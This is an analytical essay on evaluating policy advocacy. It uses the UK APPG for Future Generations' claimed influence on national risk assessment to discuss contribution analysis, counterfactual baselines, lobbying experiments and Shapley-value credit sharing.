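Mayne's fifth step is to gather new evidence, some of which should be easy to get here. The group could release the full November email, along with any message that prompted it. The group's claim becomes much stronger if Cabinet Office staff were replying to a draft of the paper, and much weaker if they were telling a list of interested people about a review already under way. The group could also publish the Deputy National Security Adviser's letter, which the impact report only paraphrases. The Royal Academy of Engineering's advice would show whether its engineers had asked for a longer horizon, and drafts of the Integrated Review would show when the promise first appeared.

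An early draft of the group's paper would help too. APPG for Future Generations' *Our research* lists a summer 2019 paper with the same description as the 2021 one. This looks like a copying error, because the description says the interviews took place before Covid. But if a 2019 version exists, it would show which criticisms the group had made before the pandemic made them obvious.

The two senior civil servants who attended the launch might know more than any document shows, but the Center for Evaluation Innovation's *Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis* notes that some decision-makers avoid crediting outsiders. Kane, Levine and colleagues (2018) warn evaluators that using the method for advocacy takes time, diplomacy and access to policymakers.

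A full contribution analysis can be a large project. BetterEvaluation describes one that examined whether two research centres had improved forest management in the Congo Basin. The evaluators used 65 interviews, 130 documents and three case studies, and had reviewers check their main findings. By contrast, the public case for the UK group contains no independent interviews with officials.

### What had changed by the end of 2025

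Hilton wrote the only detailed public review of the results, in December 2025. He had worked on the campaign and saw little beyond the public register, but his assessment is fairly modest. The table compares his findings with the recommendations he and Baylon made in 2020.

| What Hilton and Baylon recommended | What Hilton found in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Include unlikely and emerging risks | Officials assessed some risks over five years instead of two, but the public register still left out supervolcanoes and AI |
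| Move away from reasonable worst-case scenarios | Officials appeared to rely on them less |
| Have an independent body review the whole assessment | Ministers had promised in 2023 to invite outside challenge, but Hilton saw no evidence that this had happened |
| Appoint a Chief Risk Officer with some independence from ministers | The Cabinet Office had a Head of Resilience and a Resilience Director, without statutory powers or oversight of risk management |

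The register had also become more detailed, and the government had published a Resilience Framework and new guidance on checking how departments manage risk. Rees had asked whether the Treasury's spending rules undervalued preparation for rare disasters, but Hilton found no public change to them. There had also been no major effort to get households to prepare.

The omission of AI from the public register may matter less than it seems. Hilton noted that the government was funding AI safety research and that it discussed AI in its National Security Strategy. The omission of supervolcanoes is a clearer failure, because including very unlikely catastrophes was one of the paper's main aims.

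In July 2025 the government promised more outside scrutiny of its risk planning, including "red-teaming", in which people try to find flaws in a plan. An online search in late 2026 found no review of the results, so it is unclear whether the government has kept that promise.

Overall, officials changed how they assess risks more than they changed who is responsible for them. We would expect this if the government accepted technical advice that was easy to adopt and resisted advice that would have given someone the power to criticise ministers, but also if officials had planned the technical changes themselves.

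### The strongest claim the evidence supports

A good test is to tell the story without the group. In that version, Covid showed that the risk assessment method had failed, and by July 2020 the government had decided that the Integrated Review would look at it. Officials mentioned this decision to some interested outsiders in November and announced it in March 2021. They commissioned engineers to study the problem, then restored part of the five-year horizon they had dropped in 2019.

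This account fits every date in the record. It doesn't explain the Deputy National Security Adviser's letter as well, though a polite official might have written one anyway. It also leaves the similarity between the changes and the group's recommendations as a coincidence, or as a sign that anyone who studied the method would have found the same faults. A fair statement of the group's contribution has to allow for this account:

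The group's secretariat helped Lord Rees to win a Lords inquiry into risk planning. It also gave officials a detailed critique of the national risk assessment when they were reviewing it or about to review it. This probably influenced the review somewhat, and some of the later changes match the group's recommendations. But Covid-19 and the government's own plans had already made a review likely, and other organisations did much of the follow-up work.

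This conclusion is weaker than the group's own claim that the government's promise was "likely as a result of" its paper, because it doesn't include the claim that the group started the review. The word "probably" is based mainly on the letter and the matching recommendations. An email showing that officials had asked for the paper while designing their review would justify a stronger word. If the officials who designed the review had never read the paper, only the part of the conclusion about the Lords inquiry would still hold.

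The statement meets BetterEvaluation's first two conditions, since the theory of change makes sense and the group wrote and promoted the paper. The chain of results is only partly confirmed, because nobody has shown that the paper changed an official's mind. There is enough evidence to acknowledge the other influences, but not to rank them.

### How a plausible story can survive

An evaluator who relied only on the group's impact report might well have accepted the stronger claim. The group published a paper, officials showed interest, and the government promised the review that the group wanted. Howe's remark weakens the claim most, and nothing in the method would have led the evaluator to that transcript. She has to assess other influences, but she decides how hard to look for them. If she doesn't find a serious rival explanation, she may accept a plausible one simply because nobody challenged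 it.

Mayne seems to have changed his position on rival explanations. Nielsen and Lemire note that in 2011 he listed disproving them among his five criteria for inferring a cause. But in *Revisiting Contribution Analysis*, Mayne (2019) argued that outside causes play only a limited role in reaching a contribution claim. The reasoning seems to be that if every link in the chain holds, the activity contributed, even if other causes did too. That works well for a vaccination programme, where an evaluator can check that the vaccines arrived and that nurses gave the injections. In policy work, the crucial link is often an official changing their mind, which nobody can observe directly. The evaluator has to infer it from other evidence, which may fit a rival explanation equally well.

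Mayne also argued in 2019 that stakeholders' opinions are not central to a contribution claim, although BetterEvaluation suggests asking whether they agree with the story. His caution makes sense in a small field. A commenter writing for several people at CSER said in response to the group's 2021 report that the network of the group, CLTR and university researchers had probably played a significant role in the government's interest in catastrophic risk. This may well be right, but CSER had published the group's paper and belonged to the same network.

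Nielsen and Lemire reviewed 53 publications on contribution analysis and called for quality standards, which the method still lacks. Their draft standards would require evaluators to test alternative explanations systematically. They also cite James McDavid's suggestion that some evaluations are contribution analysis only in name. A funder therefore can't assume that an evaluation with that label considered other explanations. The funder could pay someone outside the organisation to explain the same events as convincingly as possible on the assumption that the organisation made no difference, and ask the organisation to reply.

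Even a careful contribution analysis doesn't measure how large a contribution was. BetterEvaluation lists "to what extent, quantitatively" among the questions the method is unsuitable for, although Mayne and others later experimented with scores for the relative importance of different causes. The statement about the UK group could therefore be true even if the government would have made all the same changes without it.

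## Estimating what would have happened anyway

To judge how much difference an organisation made, an evaluator has to estimate what the government would have done without it. The government might have adopted the same policy a few years later, a weaker version at the same time, or no policy at all, which is what people usually picture. The organisation's work is worth a different amount in each case.

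### Counting in policy-years

A policy-year is one year with the full policy in force. Suppose an institute campaigns for a law requiring the health ministry to stockpile protective masks.

| Without the institute | Formula | Example | Policy-years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | (chance with advocacy − chance without) × years in force | The institute raises the chance of a ten-year law from 20% to 35% | 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 |
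| The same law later | Start date without advocacy − start date with it | The law was coming in 2033 and starts in 2030 | 3 |
| A weaker law | (strength with advocacy − strength without) × years in force | A ten-year law was coming anyway, and the institute raises the reserve from 60% to 80% of what hospitals need | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |

Bringing forward a law that was coming anyway can therefore be worth twice as much as improving the odds of a law that probably wasn't coming. But the 1.5 is an average over possible results, in most of which the law fails, while the 3 is right only if the evaluator knows the law was coming in 2033. If there is only a 50% chance that the institute saved three years, and otherwise it saved none, the expected gain is also 1.5.

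The estimate of 3 extra years also depends on the law ending on the same date whenever it starts. If it instead expires ten years after it passes, the country has masks for ten years either way, from 2030 to 2040 or from 2033 to 2043. The earlier start then helps only if the early years matter more, for example because a pandemic arrives in 2031.

Strength is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. A reserve of 60% might give hospitals much more than 60% of the benefit if they use the masks carefully, or much less if they run out in the worst week.

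Real campaigns mix these cases. Suppose an evaluator counts only the next ten years, and that if the mask law fails this year, there is a 50% chance that parliament will pass it in three years' time, whatever the institute does. Passing the law now gives ten policy-years, while failure gives 3.5 on average, because there is a 50% chance of seven. Success now therefore adds 6.5 policy-years, and raising its chance by 15 percentage points adds about 1. An evaluator who ignored the chance of a later law would put the campaign's effect at 1.5 policy-years, which is about 50% too high.

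The general method is to multiply the chance that the policy is in force by its strength for each future year, both with and without the advocate. The advocate's effect is the sum of the yearly differences. It can be negative, for example if advocates accept a weak law this year and so remove the pressure for a strong one.

The APPG for Future Generations used the no-policy counterfactual in its first impact report, judging that an investigation of British risk management was unlikely without its work because "no one else was calling for this". That may be right about an inquiry in Parliament, but it is much less convincing for the government's own review, which ministers had already planned by July 2020. Without the group, that review would probably still have happened but changed less, so the group's impact depends on how much it improved the review.

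For the US Act of 2022, the alternatives were probably no law or a narrower one about pandemics. The same law passing a year or two later seems less likely, because Senator Portman was about to retire. The estimate should also account for the policy's strength, so someone who thinks the Act has so far delivered a tenth of what it promised should count ten years of it as one policy-year.

### From forecast to hindsight

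The 20% and 35% in the mask example are forecasts. Once the law has passed, a donor will want to know the chance that it would have failed without the institute, which is not the 15-point difference between the forecasts.

Imagine 100 copies of the country, identical until the campaign starts. With the campaign, the law passes in 35 of them. Without it, the law passes in 20. If the campaign never hurts, those 20 are all among the 35, so the campaign was necessary in the other 15. The real country is one of the 35, because the law passed there. The chance that it is one of the 15 is 15/35, or about 43%. In general:

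chance that advocacy was necessary = 1 − (chance without advocacy ÷ chance with it)

Here that is 1 − 0.20/0.35, or about 43%. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this quantity the probability of necessity. This counterfactual percentage is based only on general rates, so it can serve as the starting point for process tracing.

The forecast and the hindsight figure agree. A law that passed adds 4.3 policy-years (43% of ten years) to the institute's record, and a law that failed adds nothing. Since 35% of campaigns succeed, the average is 1.5 policy-years per campaign, as before. A funder who credits 4.3 policy-years for each win and ignores the failures will think these campaigns are worth nearly three times as much as they are.

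The formula assumes that advocacy never hurts. But campaigns can provoke opponents or link a sensible idea to an unpopular group. Suppose the campaign causes the law's defeat in 5 of the 20 countries that would have passed it anyway. The law still passes in 35 countries with the campaign, but only 15 of those would have passed it anyway, so the campaign was necessary in 20 of 35, or 57%. If it caused defeat in all 20, it was necessary in all 35 countries where the law passed. The 43% is therefore a minimum. A campaign that sometimes backfires deserves more credit where the law passes, but no more overall, because it still raises the law's chances by only 15 points.

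The two probabilities must also describe the same policy, in the same circumstances and over the same period, with advocacy as the only difference. Sensible advocates choose promising causes, so the probabilities aren't comparable if an evaluator takes the 35% from causes that had advocates and the 20% from causes that had none. If the causes that had advocates would have succeeded 30% of the time without advocacy, the chance that advocacy was necessary falls from 43% to 14%.

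Crises cause a similar problem. In the next example, the country has a 50% chance of a health crisis before the vote.

| Circumstances | Chance with advocacy | Chance without | Chance that advocacy was necessary, if the law passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 60% | 38% | 37% |
| No crisis | 10% | 2% | 80% |
| Average | 35% | 20% | 43% |

An evaluator who knows that there was a crisis should use 37% rather than the average, which applies only when she doesn't know the country's circumstances. The campaign raises the law's chances more in a crisis (by 22 percentage points, compared with 8 without one), but a law passed in a crisis is less likely to have depended on the campaign. Both of the main cases followed Covid-19, so using rates from calmer years would exaggerate the advocates' influence.

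### Finding a baseline

Judging advocates' influence depends on how likely the policy change was without them, which nobody can observe. An evaluator can start with the base rate, which is how often governments make this kind of change in comparable cases.

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) conducted the largest study of the question in Washington, *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They selected organisations from federal lobbying reports, favouring the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue they had dealt with, which produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002. They interviewed more than 300 people and followed each issue for about four years. Because lobbyists had to name their latest issue rather than one they were proud of, the sample includes obscure issues, such as how much Medicaid pays clinical social workers in nursing facilities.

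According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, 60% of campaigns failed to change policy. One of the best predictors of success was wanting to keep the existing policy, so advocates who want a new law, such as one on supervolcanoes, are at a disadvantage.

Every issue in the sample had at least one lobbyist working on it, so the remaining 40% is closer to the chance of success with advocacy than without it. The sample also includes national battles, such as the one over trade with China, and the rate for an obscure topic could be quite different. Four years may also be too short, because some proposals that failed could have passed later. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, returned to the same 98 issues to see whether the original winners were still the winners.

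Baumgartner and colleagues found that money predicted success very poorly. No correlation between individual organisations' resources and their results reached 0.10, and the side with more resources won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the type of resource. The size of an organisation's budget is therefore poor evidence of whether it changed the odds of success.

Lobbying may still have an effect. When one side mobilises, the other often does too, and their efforts can cancel out, even though either side would lose if it stopped. Rich and poor groups also often work on the same side, so they share the same result. In one case, telephone companies paid for a campaign against a telephone tax and recruited consumer groups to join it, but they lost.

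Few people lobby against preparing for asteroids, so catastrophic-risk advocates' proposals are more likely to fail from lack of attention than from opposition. Inattention is also how most issues in Washington end, according to Baumgartner and colleagues. A small advocacy effort could matter more when nobody opposes it, but it could also go unnoticed.

Allies inside government were a better predictor of success than money. A side did better on three of four measures of success when committee chairs, subcommittee chairs or department-level officials were working for it. About 40% of the advocates in the study were government officials. The 2022 Act had two such allies in Senators Portman and Peters, so its chances were probably better than those of an average bill. But such allies raise the chance of success whether or not outside advocates are involved. If the senators would have pursued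 the idea anyway, the outside advocates' share of the improvement could be small.

Bill-tracking websites offer another possible base rate, but an evaluator who counts only bills that pass under their own names will miss laws like the 2022 Act. That would set the baseline too low and give advocates too much credit.

### Committee recommendations

A more specific rate is available for parliamentary inquiries in Britain. Citing Benton and Russell (2013), the APPG for Future Generations told its donors that the government implements about 40% of select committee recommendations. The group used this figure to suggest what its new Lords committee might achieve.

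The research behind that figure covered seven House of Commons committees and included more than 50 interviews. According to the Nuffield Foundation, select committees made roughly 19,000 recommendations to central government between 1997 and 2010. The government accepted about 40% of recommendations and implemented a similar proportion. But about 40% of all recommendations asked for only a small change or for the government to continue what it was doing. About a third of those that asked for significant changes succeeded.

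A third is therefore the better starting point for a proposal such as creating a Chief Risk Officer. Even this is a guess, because the Lords committee was a one-year inquiry in a different House and couldn't keep asking ministers about its recommendations after it closed. The Nuffield Foundation lists that kind of persistence among the things that make committees influential.

The success rate also doesn't show how many changes a committee caused. Suppose the Lords committee made ten significant recommendations and the government carried out a third of them, or 3.3. If the government would have carried out two anyway, the committee caused 1.3. If there was also a 50% chance that the inquiry would have happened without the parliamentary group, the group caused about 0.7 on average. The two and the 50% are invented, but they show how a group could list three or four successes when it caused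 fewer than one.

### Countries without the advocates

An evaluator can also look at what similar countries did without such advocates. For the British reform, she could list wealthy democracies that were hit hard by Covid and had no group lobbying on extreme risks, then count how many reviewed their national risk assessments by the end of 2022. If nearly all of them did, Covid is probably enough to explain the British review. She should also check what each country changed. If many countries held reviews but only Britain looked further ahead, that would be evidence that British advocates influenced what the review changed.

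She won't find many suitable countries. If six out of ten held a review, the best estimate of the baseline is 60%, but the data would be consistent with any baseline from about 26% to 88%. If she thinks a review in Britain had a 90% chance with the advocates, the chance that they were necessary could be anywhere from 2% to 71%.

Countries also copy each other. Cambridge's CSER claimed to have inspired a Finnish report on existential risk. If that is true, British advocates affected Finland too, and using it as a comparison would understate their influence. Comparisons between countries can also overstate advocates' influence, because advocates tend to set up where politicians are already interested. Lord Rees, for example, was in Britain's upper house long before the parliamentary group hired any staff.

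Comparing parts of the same country's policy can help, because the government and the crisis are the same. If Covid alone caused the British reform, changes the advocates never asked for should have been about as common as changes they did ask for. However, advocates may have asked for whatever officials were most likely to accept.

### The missing failures

Estimating the base rate of success requires counting failed campaigns, which impact reports rarely list. Suppose an organisation runs 20 campaigns, each with a 20% chance of success whatever it does. It will win four on average, and the chance that it wins at least one is about 99%. It can therefore almost always report a victory truthfully, even though it had no effect on the outcome.

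A second organisation raises the chance of success from 20% to 35% in each of its 20 campaigns. On average it wins seven, three of them because of its own work. Its report will list more victories but otherwise look much like the first organisation's. Even a complete list of campaigns wouldn't reliably distinguish the two, because the first organisation, which has no effect, still has about a 9% chance of winning seven or more by luck. But without the list, a reader can't even tell whether seven victories came from 10 attempts or 100.

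The same thing happens across a field. If 20 small groups each try to change one policy, the few that succeed will write the case studies, and the others may have closed by the time an evaluator looks for lessons.

The UK's APPG for Future Generations was unusually open about whether advocacy had made a difference. Before the December 2019 election, researchers at Oxford and Cambridge signed a letter to party leaders and the people drafting the manifestos. The group reported no evidence that the letter had influenced any manifesto. It was less clear about the Future Generations Bill in Labour's manifesto, writing first that the bill's inclusion was "independent of us" and then that it expected to have contributed. These statements conflict unless "independent" meant only that the group hadn't asked for the bill directly.

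Evaluators can find some failed lobbying efforts in public records. American lobbying reports list bills that died as well as bills that passed, and some states also record which organisations took a position on each proposal. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) used such records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin. Few legislatures publish this kind of data, and private conversations with civil servants are not publicly recorded. Where there are no such records, an evaluator would need the organisation's own list of goals, dated before anyone knew the results.

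### Experiments on legislators

In a randomised experiment, advocates approach a randomly chosen group of legislators, and the remaining legislators show what would have happened without the approach. Researchers have run such experiments with real campaigns, but they have mostly measured what individual politicians did, not whether a law passed.

Bergan (2015) describes an experiment that he and Rick Cole ran in Michigan in 2011, during a campaign for a law requiring public schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. They randomly assigned state legislators to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls from constituents. A consulting firm phoned voters, described the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator immediately. Legislators in the groups that received calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

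Making more calls had no detectable extra effect. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely that a handful of calls may be enough. He also warns that bullying was a low-profile issue on which the parties had no clear positions, and that calls would presumably matter less on a prominent or divisive one.

In a chamber of 100, raising each legislator's chance of voting for a bill by twelve points adds about 12 votes. That would pass a bill that was going to lose 45 to 55, but it wouldn't change the outcome for one that was going to win 70 to 30. The effect on the bill's chance of passing therefore depends on the expected margin, which an evaluator needs to know before converting a result like this into policy-years.

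In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested whether political donors get better meetings. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 US House offices to meet some of its members about a bill to ban a chemical. These attendees had all donated to political campaigns. The emails called them local donors when writing to 64 randomly chosen offices, and local constituents when writing to the other 127.

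| Most senior person who agreed to meet them | "Constituents" | "Donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

A few words in an email therefore made a meeting with the member or chief of staff about five times as likely, though this estimate is based on eight offices in one group and three in the other. The difference for members of Congress alone could more easily be due to chance.

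Better access didn't visibly lead to more support. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, the same share of each group, and the House never voted on it. Kalla and Broockman say these numbers are too small to show much either way. They also note that several legislators whose offices ignored the request later cosponsored the bill. A group that had met with those offices might easily have claimed credit for their support.

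### When lobbyists provided the information

The experiments closest to ordinary lobbying had discouraging results. For *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with three lobbyists in two state legislatures from 2016 to 2018. The lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators factual information about pending bills or budget items.

| Experiment | What the lobbyist did | Measure of support | Without the information | With it |
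|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern state, 2016 | Briefed legislators in person on veterans' bills | Cosponsored the bill | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Northern state, 2016 | Emailed a one-page report on college funding | Tweeted support | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Northern state, 2017 | Emailed and posted the report | Tweeted support | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Northern state, 2018 | Emailed a letter about student aid | Tweeted support | 0% | 0% |

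None of the lobbyists produced a detectable increase. In the two college-funding experiments, legislators in both groups received a request to tweet, so those experiments tested only whether the report helped. Lobbying the same legislators in both years didn't help either.

The Southern experiment is the most informative, because the lobbyist, a disabled veteran who knew the legislature well, met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. After adjusting for differences between the bills, Camp and colleagues estimated that he lowered support by 1.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1. The true effect could plausibly range from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 3, so a 12-point gain is very unlikely, but a small one is possible.

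A member of the legislature's own staff gave the same briefings to other legislators, and 26.7% of those he briefed on a bill cosponsored it. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a nonpartisan staffer more than a lobbyist. That is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it because, by chance, two popular bills came up too often in the staffer's briefings. Adjusting for this reduced his estimated effect to 4 points, with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could be zero. The better evidence is Zelizer's earlier experiment with the same staffer, in which briefings raised cosponsorship by about 5 points.

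Other experiments that Camp and colleagues discuss had similarly mixed results. Yan (2020) found that a call from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill. Grose and colleagues (2022) found that lobbying could change a legislator's public position only when the lobbyist took the legislator's aide out to dinner instead of meeting the aide in the capitol.

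### How far this applies to small, technical campaigns

Catastrophic-risk campaigns resemble the Michigan campaign in that their issues are usually obscure and the parties seldom have fixed positions on them. But the Michigan campaign relied on ordinary voters, and it may be hard to find 22 people in one district who will phone about national risk registers. Members of Congress also hear from far more people than state legislators do.

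The null results may be weaker evidence against these campaigns' influence than they look. Camp and colleagues tested whether lobbyists could win over many legislators after bills had been written. Small groups more often try to get one senator to introduce a bill, or one official to change a clause, and Camp and colleagues say that lobbying may matter more at that stage. They also had to leave party leaders out of the 2016 experiment in the Northern state, because the lobbyist considered them too important to risk not contacting, so that experiment didn't measure the effect of lobbying them.

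These studies apply even less to the British reform. Its advocates mainly addressed the Cabinet Office, where civil servants don't cosponsor bills or depend on voters, and their work depended on relationships that lasted for months or years. None of the experiments measured the effect of that kind of advocacy.

The experiments are still useful for checking particular claims. If a group says its briefing paper persuaded 20 legislators to support a bill, an evaluator should doubt it, because several careful attempts to produce that effect failed. If the group says it got a meeting with a chief of staff, she should ask what the meeting changed. If it says it suggested a clause to a committee's staff before the first draft, the experiments don't bear on the claim, and she has to rely on evidence from the case itself.

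A small group could run its own experiment, for instance by briefing 20 randomly chosen offices out of 40 and waiting a few months before briefing the rest. But if 10% of offices would have acted anyway, the briefing would have to raise that share to roughly 50% for the group to have a good chance of detecting the effect. Offices also talk to each other, which would make it harder to compare the briefed offices with those still waiting.

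A cheaper option is to ask a few outsiders, before the campaign starts, to estimate the chance that the policy will pass by a certain date with and without the campaign. Their guesses may be poor, but nobody can adjust them after the vote. If the advocacy group does this for every campaign, it will also have a record of the campaigns that failed.

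## Dividing credit among several organisations

Most policy changes have several contributors, so a donor comparing organisations has to decide how to split the credit. The usual rules can give very different results. In the example below, one group gets 20%, 33% or 100% of the credit for the same law, depending on the rule.

### Three rules and one law

Suppose three groups campaign for a law requiring hospitals to keep a month's fuel for their generators. Group A spends 20 days drafting the text, Group B spends 50 days finding a member of parliament to sponsor it, and Group C spends 30 days persuading the finance ministry not to block it. The law passes, but it would have failed if any one of the groups had not done its work.

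If the evaluator divides credit by days worked, the three groups receive 20%, 50% and 30%. If the evaluator uses counterfactual credit instead, each group receives 100% because the law would not have passed without it, and the total for one law is 300%.

The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, comes from imagining that the groups join one at a time and looking for the one whose arrival turns failure into success. That depends on the order, so the rule averages over all of them:

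Shapley value = average, over every order of joining, of what a group adds when it arrives

If the finance ministry instead had no objection and C also spent its 30 days looking for a sponsor, the law would need A's text and one sponsor. Either B or C would then have been enough to find the sponsor.

| Order of joining | Who completes the law if all three are needed | Who completes it if A and either B or C are enough |
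|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C | B |
| A, C, B | B | C |
| B, A, C | C | A |
| B, C, A | A | A |
| C, A, B | B | A |
| C, B, A | A | A |

Suppose groups A, B and C all campaigned for a law. Each group's Shapley value is the share of the six possible joining orders in which the law gains enough support to pass when that group joins. If the law needed all three groups, each completes the required support in two orders, so each has a value of 1/3. If it needed A and either B or C, A completes the support in four orders and B and C in one each, so their values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

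| Group | Attribution share in both cases | Counterfactual, all needed | Shapley, all needed | Counterfactual, A and either B or C | Shapley, A and either B or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 100% | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| B | 50% | 100% | 33% | 0% | 17% |
| C | 30% | 100% | 33% | 0% | 17% |

The law needed either B or C to find a sponsor, but the counterfactual percentages make both look useless because each could have replaced the other. If a funder closed both groups on that basis, the law would not pass. The Shapley values give B and C some credit, and still give A the most because nobody could have replaced it.

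The attribution shares are the same in both cases because the groups worked the same number of days. If B had been slower and taken 100 days to find the same sponsor, its share would have risen to 67%. The definition used by weeatquince, who ran the UK parliamentary group's secretariat, counts only "meaningful" work. An evaluator can therefore ignore wasted days, but has to judge which days were wasted.

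The Shapley value also works with probabilities. Suppose the law had a 40% chance of passing if none, one or two of the groups campaigned, and was certain to pass if all three did. Each group has a counterfactual percentage of 60%. Together they raised the chance by 60 percentage points, so each has a Shapley value of 20%, and none gets credit for the 40% chance that existed without them.

### The argument for Shapley values

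In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) argued that people who want to do good should judge themselves by their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each fund a separate $1,000 project that does 10. The separate projects do more good in total (20 units). But the joint project needs both donors, so each can claim all 15 units as counterfactual impact, compared with 10 for a separate project. If both try to maximise their counterfactual impact, they will choose the joint project. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so maximising Shapley value leads them to the better option.

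Counterfactual credit can also be zero for every contributor. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, so it would have existed even without one of them. Each man therefore has a counterfactual impact of zero but a Shapley value of one half.

Sempere points out that the Shapley value is also the only rule for dividing credit that meets four mathematical conditions. The credits must add up to the total achieved. Interchangeable contributors must get equal credit, and a contributor who never makes any difference must get none. A contributor's credit for two achievements together must equal the sum of their credit for each. David Manheim goes further in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, calling the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for situations where people cooperate.

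That is too strong. The conditions are reasonable for dividing credit, but they don't justify using the result to decide what to do next.

Suppose Bob has already paid $1,000 to the joint project and can't get it back. Alice can now add 15 units by joining him or 10 by giving elsewhere. Her Shapley value is 7.5 if she joins and 10 if she gives elsewhere, so if she compares those values she will give elsewhere, and Bob's money will achieve nothing. She should fund the joint project and then share the credit for it.

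A defender of Shapley values can reply that Alice miscalculated. Bob has already decided, so she should treat his money as fixed. She is then the only player, and with one player the Shapley value equals the counterfactual impact. The defender is right, but has conceded that a donor facing other people's settled plans should look at the difference her own money makes.

Plans are often less settled than they look, though. Foundations watch each other, and if one always waits for others to pay first, the others may start waiting too. Sempere sees it as an advantage that the Shapley value ignores who acted first, since otherwise Alice could let Bob pay, then pay the second half and claim credit for all 15 units.

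An organisation's share of past credit can be a poor guide to what a new grant would achieve. Suppose the hospital law is up for renewal, A and C are at work again, and B, whose Shapley value for the original law was 1/6, will close without a grant. If C is certain to find a sponsor, saving B adds nothing to the chance of renewal. If there is a 30% chance that C will fail and B would certainly succeed, saving B raises that chance by 30 percentage points. The donor needs to know how reliable C is, which she can't learn from B's share of the credit.

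### Who counts as one contributor

Shapley values also depend on how an evaluator groups people. Sempere gives an invented example in which an Indian state vaccinates 30% of its 10 million people, and a charity's reminders raise that to 35%. If the government is counted as one contributor, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations. If it is counted as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's credit falls to about 45,000.

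An organisation's share of the credit can depend on how contributors are counted, which is a serious difficulty in a field as small as catastrophic-risk policy. Suppose a law could not have passed without all three of its contributors, so each gets 1/3 of the credit. If one of them, A, were instead two organisations that each drafted half of the law, there would be four necessary contributors with 1/4 each, and A's two halves would together get 1/2 for the same work. Jared Brown worked for two organisations that promoted the US Act of 2022, so an evaluator would have to decide whether to count them as one.

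The calculation also needs a value for every possible combination of contributors. Three groups have eight combinations, including the one with no groups in it, and ten groups have 1,024. Only one combination actually happens, so the evaluator has to guess the values of the rest. For a real campaign, using the Shapley value as a check on double counting is therefore more sensible than reporting it to the nearest percent. Without that check, a funder who pays for all three groups behind the hospital law and adds up their counterfactual percentages will count three laws instead of one.

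### How the parliamentary group scored itself

Unusually, the UK parliamentary group published both an attribution share and a counterfactual percentage, then revised them. It also rated each policy change low, medium or high by how far the change advanced the group's goals.

| Claimed win | Score in 2021 | Score in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish plan for a Future Generations Commissioner | Medium impact, attribution 95%, counterfactual 95% | Low impact, attribution 45%, counterfactual 95% |
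| UK promise to review risk assessment | High impact, attribution 85%, counterfactual 67% | Merged with the Lords committee: medium impact, attribution 50%, counterfactual 67% |

The *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021* based the 85% on signs of official interest in the group's paper, such as the thank-you letter. The group knew of one other publication that called for a review, but had no reason to think officials had paid it much attention. Before writing the paper, the group would have put the chance of a review anyway at under 10%. But the government agreed so easily that the group put the chance that the review would not have happened otherwise at only 67%. In July 2020, Earl Howe said the government would look at its risk assessment process, which suggests that even 67% was too high.

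In 2025, weeatquince lowered the UK attribution share to 50% because others, including the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, had worked to get the recommendations adopted. The Scottish share fell to 45% because other organisations had kept up the pressure since 2021.

Both explanations are honest, but they show that what the group was scoring had changed. Work done after 2021 can't have caused a promise made in 2021. The original shares described who won the promises, while the new ones describe who did the work over the whole period, including the follow-up. Both are useful, but the fall from 95% to 45% doesn't mean the group had found a mistake in its first estimate.

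The counterfactual percentages should then have changed too. If several organisations spent four years pressing for the same reforms, some of those reforms would probably have happened without the group, even if it asked first. But weeatquince carried the Scottish 95% over from the earlier report and gave no new reason for the 67%. The 67% now also covers the Lords committee, a separate decision by a different body. For the committee alone, 67% may well be too low, since the secretariat helped Lord Rees set up the inquiry.

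A group can have both a low attribution share and a high counterfactual percentage, as Group A did in the hospital example, with 20% and 100%. The Scottish scores could both be right if the group started work that would never have begun otherwise and others then did most of it. But another organisation's account makes that doubtful.

### The Scottish promise

The parliamentary group became involved in Scotland when Philippa Whitford, a Scottish National Party (SNP) member of the UK Parliament, showed interest in a future generations law at one of the group's events. According to the *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021*, the secretariat introduced her to the Welsh Future Generations Commissioner, helped to draft a resolution for the SNP's conference, and gathered Scottish charities to hear about it. The conference passed the resolution in November 2020. The SNP, which governed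 Scotland, then put a bill in its manifesto for the May 2021 election.

Scotland's International Development Alliance gives a different history in *Wellbeing & sustainable development*. It had been calling for a Wellbeing and Sustainable Development Bill since 2020, and says that in May 2021 it "and other organisations" secured the new government's commitment. Its timeline doesn't mention Whitford or the parliamentary group.

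The manifesto gives the Alliance's claim some support. The promised bill had the Alliance's title, and the parliamentary group itself thought that other charities had got the name changed. The manifesto also said that public bodies must "take full account" of how their choices affect sustainable development in the short and long term, and the Alliance describes its own demand in almost the same words. But the Alliance may have copied the phrase from the manifesto later. An earlier Alliance proposal containing those words would be good evidence that the manifesto took them from the Alliance.

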